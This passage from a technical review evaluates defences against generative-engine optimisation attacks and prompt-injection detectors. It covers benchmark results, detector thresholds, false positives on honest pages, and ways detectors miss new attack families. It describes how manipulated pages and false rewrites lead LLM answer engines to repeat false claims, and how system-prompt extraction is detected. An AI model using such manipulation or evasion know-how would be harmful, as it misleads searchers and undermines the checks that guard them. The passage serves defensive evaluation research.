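Nimase and colleagues scored 15 methods on the same 729 product descriptions and other texts, so their comparison is better suited to showing which attacks resemble one another. Besides perplexity, they used two signals that were not trained on the attacks. One was a list of 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "top choice". The other was a judge, the language model Qwen2.5-14B, which assessed whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system. They set the judge's threshold to flag 6% of the original descriptions, the same rate as the word list.

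In the table below, rank gain is the average number of places a text climbs, divided by the length of the list, so 0.125 is about one place in a list of ten. The last two columns show the gain left after replacing every flagged text with its original.

| Method | Contains listed words | Flagged by judge | Rank gain | Left after judge | Left after word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 3% | 100% | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
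| StealthRank | 54% | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 |
| RAF | 21% | 55% | 0.026 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| TAP, Llama attacker | 44% | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 |
| TAP, Qwen attacker | 43% | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 |
| Quotes | 40% | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Statistics | 19% | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| Citations | 42% | 63% | 0.098 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| Content Improvement | 74% | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
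| LLM Guidance | 39% | 18% | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.048 |
| Authoritative | 31% | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

STS, StealthRank and RAF append optimised strings. All three leave some unnatural text, and the judge removed all of their small gains. The last six methods are rewriting styles. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the rewrites, yet the judge flagged between 10% and 76% of them, depending on the style. The judge treats added quotes, statistics and citations fairly similarly, perhaps because each is a visible piece of evidence, but it misses most rewrites in an authoritative tone. The word list groups the attacks differently, catching most of the Content Improvement rewrites but few of the added statistics. Which attacks count as similar therefore depends on the signal used to detect them, as the theory suggests.

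The name of an attack family is an unreliable guide to how different a new attack is from known ones, because the same method can produce texts that are much easier or harder to detect. In TAP, a language model proposes text to append, tries it on the ranker, and develops the versions that rank best. The judge flagged 60% of the texts when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them, but only 22% when Qwen2.5-14B did. A change of writing model was one of the easier kinds of "unseen" described earlier, yet here it lowered detection by 38 points while the rank gain stayed the same.

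For every method with a gain of at least 0.05, the judge distinguished its texts from originals better than chance, with an AUC of at least 0.72. Detection was much less useful at a fixed threshold. Content Improvement kept most of its gain because the judge mainly flagged rewrites that had not helped their target. When Nimase and colleagues combined the judge with the word list and allowed about 10% of originals to be flagged, TAP with the Qwen attacker kept 0.081 of its 0.177 gain.

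The source and target in the bound include honest pages, which can also differ between the two. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold to flag 5% of the originals in four datasets, the judge flagged 13 of the 30 originals (43%) in the fifth. A drop in accuracy on a new dataset may therefore have little to do with the attack.

### When different families share one trace

AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, had an average recall of 99.98% on held-out attack families. It links each query to the most similar earlier query from the same session, if the two are similar enough. The high recall is less surprising because the classifier in the held-out test received only the similarity scores and the pattern of links, not the words of the queries.

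An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same request builds up a large group of closely linked queries, however each one is worded. The four families may therefore differ a lot as text but look almost identical to the classifier. If so, AdvGuard generalises only to attacks that produce such a group. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, some attacks succeed with one query, and the queries in a series need not stay similar. AdvGuard also analyses links only once a group contains 30 queries. Until then, it relies on a separate detector that analyses their wording.

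The held-out test was also fairly easy because half of its examples were attacks. In more realistic traffic, where one query in ten was an attack, the full system's recall ranged from 91.14% to 100% and its false positive rate was as high as 3.4%.

The text of a single manipulated page contains no such series of attempts. An operator who stored successive versions of pages might find one if a seller kept redrafting, but not if the seller's first draft worked.

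### Reporting distance beside transfer

A study could report a distance for each held-out attack family using pages it already has. The researchers would train a simple classifier to tell the held-out family's pages from those of the known attacks, test it on separate queries, and convert its error into a distance with the formula above. If every family rewrites the same source pages, as in GEO-DefenseBench, differences in topic would not inflate the distance.

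It would help to measure the distance between attacks both in a standard representation of the text, so that studies could be compared, and in the defence's own internal representation. If two attacks are far apart as text but close together inside the defence, and recall is high on both, the defence has probably found something they share. That would be much better evidence of generalisation than high recall on a family whose text was already similar to the known attacks.

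Two checks would make the distances easier to interpret. The researchers could measure the distance between random halves of one family, which should be close to zero. Any excess would show how noisy the method is. They could also train the defence on the old and new attacks together to estimate $\lambda$. If the defence still failed on the new attack, poor transfer would not be the cause.

In an invented example, both defences are trained on one style of fluent rewriting, and each flags 2% of honest pages.

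| Held-out family | Text distance | Recall, defence A | Recall, defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rewriting style | 0.4 | 95% | 88% |
| Appended reviews | 1.2 | 60% | 81% |
| Hidden instructions | 1.8 | 15% | 74% |

Over the whole range, A loses 80 points and B loses 14, but anyone who tested only the other rewriting style would conclude that A transfers better. If separate studies had tested A on the first family and B on the third, a reader comparing their main results would choose the wrong defence.

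It is not known how far GEO Defender's four unseen methods are from its training methods. All four produce fluent rewrites, which suggests that they are close. But Chu and colleagues' classifier could usually tell groups of GEO methods apart, so methods that fit this description may be less alike than it implies. A defence could still transfer between them. For example, one method might write longer pages, which would make it easy to distinguish from the others but no harder to detect.

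## What the defence detects, and what it costs honest pages

A defence can do well against new attacks by detecting language-model rewriting rather than manipulation. Suppose an operator trains it to tell original web pages from attack pages, and a language model wrote all the attack pages by rewriting originals. The easiest difference to learn may be the signs of rewriting. The defence would then catch any attack that rewrites a page, including methods nobody has published yet, and its transfer gap would be close to zero. But it would also flag the pages of an honest camera shop that had used a language model to tidy up its product descriptions.

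### The control that separates rewriting from manipulation

The table compares an ideal rewriting detector with an ideal manipulation detector.

| Page | Rewriting detector | Manipulation detector |
|---|---|---|
| Honest original | Passes | Passes |
| Manipulative rewrite by a language model | Flags | Flags |
| Honest rewrite by a language model | Flags | Passes |
| Manipulative page written by hand | Passes | Flags |

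A test that contains only honest originals and manipulative rewrites can't distinguish a detector of manipulation from a detector of rewriting, because both get every page right. The most useful control is an honest rewrite of the same page, made with the same model as the attack and changing about as much of the text. If the honest rewrites changed less, a defence could pass by measuring the amount of change.

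The purpose of the honest rewrite also affects what the control tests. Chu and colleagues used grammar corrections, which test whether a detector reacts to machine-written text. If the model also adds headings and makes the page's own statistics and sources more prominent, the control tests whether the detector reacts to optimisation in general. The second test is harder to pass and matters more to publishers who use GEO honestly.

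GEO-DefenseBench appears to have neither control, because Li and colleagues seem not to have rewritten its honest pages. GEO Defender's broadly consistent results across seven rewriting methods therefore don't rule out that it mainly detects rewriting. The high rate of honest citations doesn't rule this out either, because it mainly shows that ordinary web pages still get cited. Some of those pages were probably optimised before the search found them, but Li and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

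The benchmarks also disagree about what counts as an attack. Li and colleagues count rewrites that leave the facts unchanged as attacks. Zheng and colleagues treat such rewrites as legitimate optimisation, and count a false positive if a defence blocks one. If the camera seller's page gained clearer headings and a more confident tone but no false statement, a defence would score better on the first benchmark for demoting it and worse on the second for blocking it. An operator has to decide how such pages should be treated before either false positive rate is of much use.

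### Counter-GEO-Bench

Counter-GEO-Bench has the stronger control. Zheng and colleagues began with 1,000 queries, each with five pages from Google's top results, and used one page per query as the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated a false claim for each query and rewrote the target page twice. In the faithful version, it was allowed to restructure the text and highlight the page's own statistics, quotations and sources, but not to add or change facts. In the false version, it had to make the false claim in at least three places and was allowed to make up evidence for it. Both versions passed the quality check for 250 queries. Zheng and colleagues removed three after a manual check, leaving 247.

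Each query was run with the original target page, the faithful rewrite and the false rewrite, while the other four pages stayed the same. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 35B and Llama 4 Scout wrote the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each answer asserted the false claim, and gave half a point if the answer hedged or also gave the truth. Opus agreed with one human annotator on 124 of 150 answers and with the other on 137. The two annotators agreed with each other on 123.

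The table gives the average attack success rate for the three models and the percentage of retrieved pieces of text that each filter blocked in each condition.

| Defence | ASR | Original page | Faithful rewrite | False rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | – | – | – |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2 | 2.30 | 2.16 | 10.27 |

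IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3 are general guardrails that check for harmful or unsafe content. They rarely intervened, because a fluent page with a false claim about a camera contains nothing unsafe. A third general guardrail, NeMo Self-Check, has the answering model check whether its draft follows from the retrieved text. An answer that repeats a false page does follow from that page, so this check is unlikely to catch the attack.

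NeMo cut the attack success rate by about 5.1 percentage points on Gemma and Qwen, more than the 3.2 points that Zheng and colleagues give as the largest reduction by a general guardrail. Their figure is correct for the two filters. NeMo still wasn't useful. With Qwen, it refused to answer 12 queries when every page was in its original form and only 8 when one page was false. With Llama 4, the attack success rate was 0.4%, which would have looked almost perfect in a test without honest pages, but NeMo also refused 98.4% of queries on original pages.

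Even the small reductions may be partly noise. Granite Guardian blocked 0.61% of roughly 2,780 pieces in the false condition, or about 17. With Llama 4 as the answering model, the outcome got worse for 74 queries and better for 57. Since 17 removals can have affected at most 17 queries, most of these 131 changes probably came from variation between runs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the filter strengthened some attacks by removing honest text that contradicted the false claim, but this could account for at most 17 of the 74 worse outcomes. C-GEO Guard's reduction of 26.5 points is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

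The control gives fairly clear evidence that C-GEO Guard responds to false claims rather than to rewriting. The four other pages were the same in all three conditions, so any difference in the block rate should come almost entirely from the target page. A faithful rewrite of that page lowered the rate by 0.14 percentage points, while one with a false claim raised it by 8 points. A guard that detected rewriting would have raised the rate in both cases. The effect on the false page itself was probably much larger than 8 points. The 2,780 pieces amount to about 11 per query, close to the 12 that the answering model reads, so most of them probably came from the unchanged pages. If a fifth came from the target page, the guard blocked about 40 percentage points more of that page's text when it was false.

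The guard also did little harm to answer accuracy. Across the original and faithful conditions, accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points, with changes for individual models ranging from −1.8 to +1.6 points.

### How C-GEO Guard learns the difference

C-GEO Guard judges a piece of text by its vector, which has 768 numbers and length 1. The model is small, with 184 million parameters, and its training compares vectors in groups. For an attack piece $a$, another attack piece $p$, and a set of contrasting pieces $n$, the usual form of its loss is

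$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{\gamma\,a\cdot p}}{e^{\gamma\,a\cdot p}+\sum_n e^{\gamma\,a\cdot n}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale and the products measure similarity. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 20, that the two attack pieces have a similarity of 0.70, and that the only contrasting piece is a faithful rewrite with a similarity of 0.65 to $a$. The loss is then 0.31. If training pulls the two attacks together, to 0.80, and pushes the faithful rewrite away, to 0.50, the loss falls to about 0.002.

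The choice of contrasting pieces largely determines what the guard can learn. Many come from the faithful rewrite of the page the attack was made from. These share the attack's topic, the model that wrote it and much of its optimised style, so the guard can't use any of those features to tell the two apart well. Others come from faithful rewrites of other pages and from unaltered pages.

The guard's centres represent eight attack classes, such as fake authority, fake citations and floods of reviews. If $S_k$ is the set of training pieces in class $k$ and $e_i$ is the vector of piece $i$, the centre is

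$$c_k=\frac{\bar e_k}{\lVert\bar e_k\rVert},\qquad \bar e_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i\in S_k}e_i$$

At the main threshold of 0.90, the guard would block a piece whose similarity is 0.93 to the fake-citation centre and 0.70 to every other centre. It would pass a faithful rewrite whose highest similarity to any centre is 0.82.

The guard never checks facts, so it must be detecting something that usually accompanies false claims. In the benchmark, this could be one of several things. False rewrites repeat a claim and may invent experts and studies, while faithful rewrites can use only those already on the page. False rewrites also change more of the text. The quality check gives them full marks for a similarity to the original of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for faithful rewrites. As a control, the faithful rewrites are well matched to the false ones for topic and rewriting model, but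 less well for the amount of change.

The training data may strengthen the guard's reliance on large changes. About 18 of the examples labelled honest are attempted false rewrites that stayed very close to the original, with a similarity above 0.98. Some may still contain the false claim, and if so, the guard learned to accept false claims that come with few other changes. These examples are a small part of the training set, but a seller who alters one figure on an otherwise unchanged page would produce similar text.

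### Transfer to another writer and another template

Zheng and colleagues also tested the guard on new rewrites by GPT-5.5, with Qwen as the answering model and the threshold still at 0.90. The last column shows the guard's effect on answer accuracy, in percentage points, when the target page was a faithful rewrite.

| Rewrites | ASR, no defence | ASR, guard | Relative reduction | Accuracy, faithful rewrites |
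|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, original template | 55.9 | 29.4 | 47.4% | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5, original template | 55.7 | 22.1 | 60.4% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.5, independent template | 50.6 | 34.4 | 32.0% | +1.3 |

The 60.4% reduction is good evidence that the guard doesn't depend on Sonnet's phrasing, since it did better on a rewriting model it was not trained on. But it also did more harm to honest pages. The share of blocked pieces in the faithful condition rose from 2.16% to 2.80%, and accuracy fell by the equivalent of about ten queries. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an operator should choose a single threshold using text from several rewriting models, since the operator won't know which model an attacker used.

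The independent template is a harder test because it doesn't name the attack classes or require the false claim to appear three times. The guard still cut the attack success rate by 16.2 points, so it had learned more than the original instructions. But the relative reduction was only about half of what it achieved on GPT-5.5 rewrites with the original template, where the change of rewriting model hadn't weakened the defence. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the guard may have had less to detect because the false claim needed less repetition.

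Neither test holds out an attack class, since all eight have a centre in the guard and appear in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study attacks outside these classes or attackers who know about the detector. The results therefore cover new queries, a new writer and a new template, but not a new attack mechanism.

Holding out a class would be difficult with the existing data, because each rewrite in the benchmark belongs to 3.3 classes on average. Of the 247 false rewrites, 222 use fake authority and 220 undermine the true alternatives to the false claim, so at least 195 do both. If the training rewrites have a similar mix, the centres for these two classes are averages of mostly the same text and probably lie close together, so removing one centre would change little. Removing every rewrite that uses fake authority would leave only about a tenth of the data.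 A proper test would need new rewrites that each belong to a single class.

The guard's performance was uneven even on the known classes. It reduced the attack success rate by 60% for claims disguised as forum posts, but by only 22% for claims in structured formats that language models can easily extract. The forum result comes from only 15 queries and the structured one from 36, so the exact figures are uncertain.

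### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

A detector can miss a new attack even if its scores still separate the attack's pages from honest ones. Suppose honest pages score between 0.40 and 0.75, known attacks between 0.90 and 0.98, and a new attack between 0.80 and 0.88. Every attack page scores higher than every honest page, so the AUC is 1, but with the threshold at 0.90 the detector misses every page made by the new attack.

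In this example, the operator could choose a better threshold without seeing the new attack, by setting it just above the honest pages' scores. Real scores for honest and manipulated pages usually overlap, so a lower threshold also flags more honest pages. The table shows, in per cent, C-GEO Guard's results on the pieces that Zheng and colleagues set aside for choosing the threshold.

| Threshold | Attack pieces blocked | Faithful rewrites blocked | Unaltered text blocked |
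|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 64.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.85 | 87.2 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.80 | 95.4 | 13.6 | 16.3 |
| 0.75 | 97.9 | 20.2 | 22.5 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 catches a further 22.6% of attack pieces but more than triples the false positives. The guard blocks fewer faithful rewrites than unaltered pieces at all four thresholds, which is further evidence that it doesn't detect rewriting itself.

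Research on malicious prompts has measured these problems in more detail. Prompts differ greatly from web pages, so the numbers don't carry over, but thresholds probably fail in the same ways. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several detectors on collections of prompts they had not been trained on. In one test, the harmless prompts deliberately contained words typical of attacks. A simple detector based on word frequencies had an AUC of 0.92, but it caught only 23% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, 54% at 5%, and 75% at 10%.

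Akinrele and Gowda used the test results to choose the threshold for each of these rates, which an operator facing a new attack couldn't do. Recalibration therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because some harmless prompts scored as high as most attacks. This is compatible with an AUC of 0.92, because AUC averages over all pairs of prompts, while a strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless prompts.

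A fall in F1 score can also make a threshold problem look worse than it is. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* reports a leave-one-attack-out test of its detector. At the high-sensitivity setting, the average AUC on held-out families was between 0.87 and 0.90, about the same as in ordinary testing, but the F1 score fell from between 0.81 and 0.86 to about 0.5. The detector has no trained parameters, so holding out a family changes only the threshold, and the stable AUC is not evidence that anything learned has transferred.

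The F1 score also fell because the held-out tests had a smaller share of attacks. The ordinary test had 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, while each held-out family had only 100 to 312 attacks and about 1,012 harmless prompts. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags 15% of harmless prompts would have an F1 score of 0.82 with 1,012 attacks, but 0.63 with 200. Threshold transfer may explain some of the remaining fall to 0.5, but the published averages don't separate the two causes. Recall and false positive rates would have made the comparison clearer, because neither depends on the number of attacks.

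### Missed attacks with scores near zero

Sometimes the detector gives a new attack almost the lowest possible score. *Confidently Wrong* examines three released prompt-injection detectors, one from Protect AI and two from Meta. For each, it sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on 399 harmless prompts, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, and keeps that threshold for other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. The paper measures how confident a detector was about the attacks it missed:

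$$S=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}(1-p_i)$$

Here $M$ is the set of missed attacks and $p_i$ is the probability of attack that the detector gave to attack $i$. Two missed attacks with scores of 0.02 and 0.48 would give a severity of 0.75. The measured severities were all between 0.99 and 1.00, so the missed attacks scored close to zero on average. Moderately lowering the threshold would have caught few of them, and drastically lowering it could help only if harmless text scored even lower.

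The usual measure of calibration can hide this. It groups texts with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's predicted probability of attack and its actual share of attacks. For one of Meta's detectors, this error was 0.06 on emails and tables that contained scams or misinformation, which would pass a normal audit. On the attacks alone, it was 0.91. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so the detector could be badly wrong about nearly all the attacks without raising the overall error much. Manipulated pages may be even rarer in ordinary search, which would make the usual measure less informative still.

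*Confidently Wrong* attributes the misses to detectors that had learned to respond mainly to harmful wording, not to the presence of an injected instruction. Its experiment, designed much like the control for rewriting, separately varies whether an instruction has harmful or harmless wording and whether it stands alone or sits inside a document. The detectors missed many harmlessly worded instructions that changed what the model did, such as one to answer in another language. Because the attacks in a standard test often have harmful wording too, an operator could easily have thought the detectors recognised injection in general.

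### Honest text that resembles an attack

A detector that relies on a feature common in attacks will also flag honest text with that feature. Prompt-injection researchers call this over-defence. *PIDS-Bench* measures it with 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about computer security or about how to write instructions for a chatbot. Of these, 872 come from public collections, and the benchmark's developers wrote the other 600.

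The best detector trained for the benchmark had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts and flagged 1.24% of the harmless ones. Among harmless prompts that resemble attacks, it flagged 31% of those from public collections and 48% of those the developers wrote. These prompts are a stress test, not a sample of normal traffic. But people who work in computer security often ask such questions, so the 1.24% figure would greatly understate how often the detector flags their harmless prompts.

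No threshold gave any of the three trained detectors an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or fewer of the attack-like prompts from public collections. To reach that F1 score, even the best detector had to flag about 23% of them. In one training run, 32% of the attack-like prompts scored at least 0.9, so these were confident errors.

Adding harmless examples of this kind to the training data helped only on similar text. It nearly eliminated false positives on prompts the developers wrote, but left many on prompts from public collections. C-GEO Guard could have the same weakness, because its training and main test used faithful rewrites by the same model. Its false positive rate was slightly higher on GPT-5.5's faithful rewrites, which is consistent with this. Faithful rewrites by people, or by marketing tools with other habits, would be a harder test.

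Handwritten rules can cause over-defence even though they involve no training. Akinrele and Gowda gave their word-frequency detector extra signals for phrases typical of attacks, such as references to the system's instructions. The signals raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.74 on one unfamiliar collection, but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.78 on the collection whose harmless prompts contained attack-like words. Recall at a 5% false positive rate on that collection fell from 54% to 5%.

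One of the baseline defences in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) is a comparable filter for search, which looks for 24 phrases typical of GEO, including "expert-curated" and "machine-readable listing". Such phrases suggest that a page has been optimised, not that its claims are false. The camera seller can leave them out without losing anything, while an honest shop whose experts did choose its cameras may keep using them.

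Defences are unlikely to harm all honest publishers equally. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* warns that a strict filter against promotion may penalise small publishers who describe their own products legitimately, and that a permissive one favours anyone who can produce a lot of content. Independent reviews can be relied on to mention a large camera maker's products, but a small maker may have only its own page. The survey therefore recommends judging defences by their effects on source diversity and competition, as well as by false positives. An average false-positive rate across all honest pages would not show whether a filter mostly removed small sellers.

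### What a small error rate does to a search engine

A false positive rate of about 1% can still mean that most flagged pages are honest. If a share $q$ of all pages is manipulated, and a filter has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of flagged pages that are manipulated is

$$\frac{rq}{rq+f(1-q)}$$

SCI-Defense's overall results on the attacks it was designed for are close to a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 1.2%. If one page in 1,000 is manipulated, a filter with those rates would flag 930 of the 1,000 manipulated pages in a million, along with 11,988 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only about 7% of the flagged pages would be manipulated. For half of them to be manipulated, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.1%.

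The proportion of flagged pages that are manipulated depends heavily on the share of all pages that are manipulated, which is an assumption here. If one page in ten were manipulated, as in the camera query, about 90% of flagged pages would be manipulated. The same filter could therefore work well for popular shopping queries and poorly for ordinary questions. An operator could use different thresholds for the two, but would need to estimate how common manipulation is in each.

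For searchers, the more relevant figure is how often a query loses an honest page. With ten honest pages and independent errors, the probability of losing at least one is

$$1-(1-0.012)^{10}\approx 11\%$$

The filter's errors probably aren't independent, because pages about the same subject share vocabulary and style. If the filter always flagged all ten pages for a query or none of them, only 1.2% of queries would lose any pages, but those queries would lose all ten. The average loss is 0.12 honest pages per query whether or not the errors are independent. Judging by C-GEO Guard's accuracy figures, losing one page in ten may hardly affect the answer, but the publisher of that page loses any chance of being cited in it.

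A defence that transfers badly to a new attack catches fewer manipulated pages but, if its false positive rate is unchanged, flags just as many honest ones. If recall drops from 93% to 30%, the filter still flags the same 11,988 honest pages but catches only 300 manipulated ones, so about 2% of flagged pages are manipulated.

A test that contains no honest optimised pages can also greatly underestimate the false positive rate. Suppose that a tenth of honest pages are optimised, and that a defence which partly detects rewriting flags 30% of those and 1.2% of the rest. Its true false positive rate is then 4.1%, but a test without optimised pages would measure 1.2%. Nearly three quarters of the honest pages it flags are optimised ones. If errors are independent, about 34% of queries with ten honest pages would have at least one flagged.
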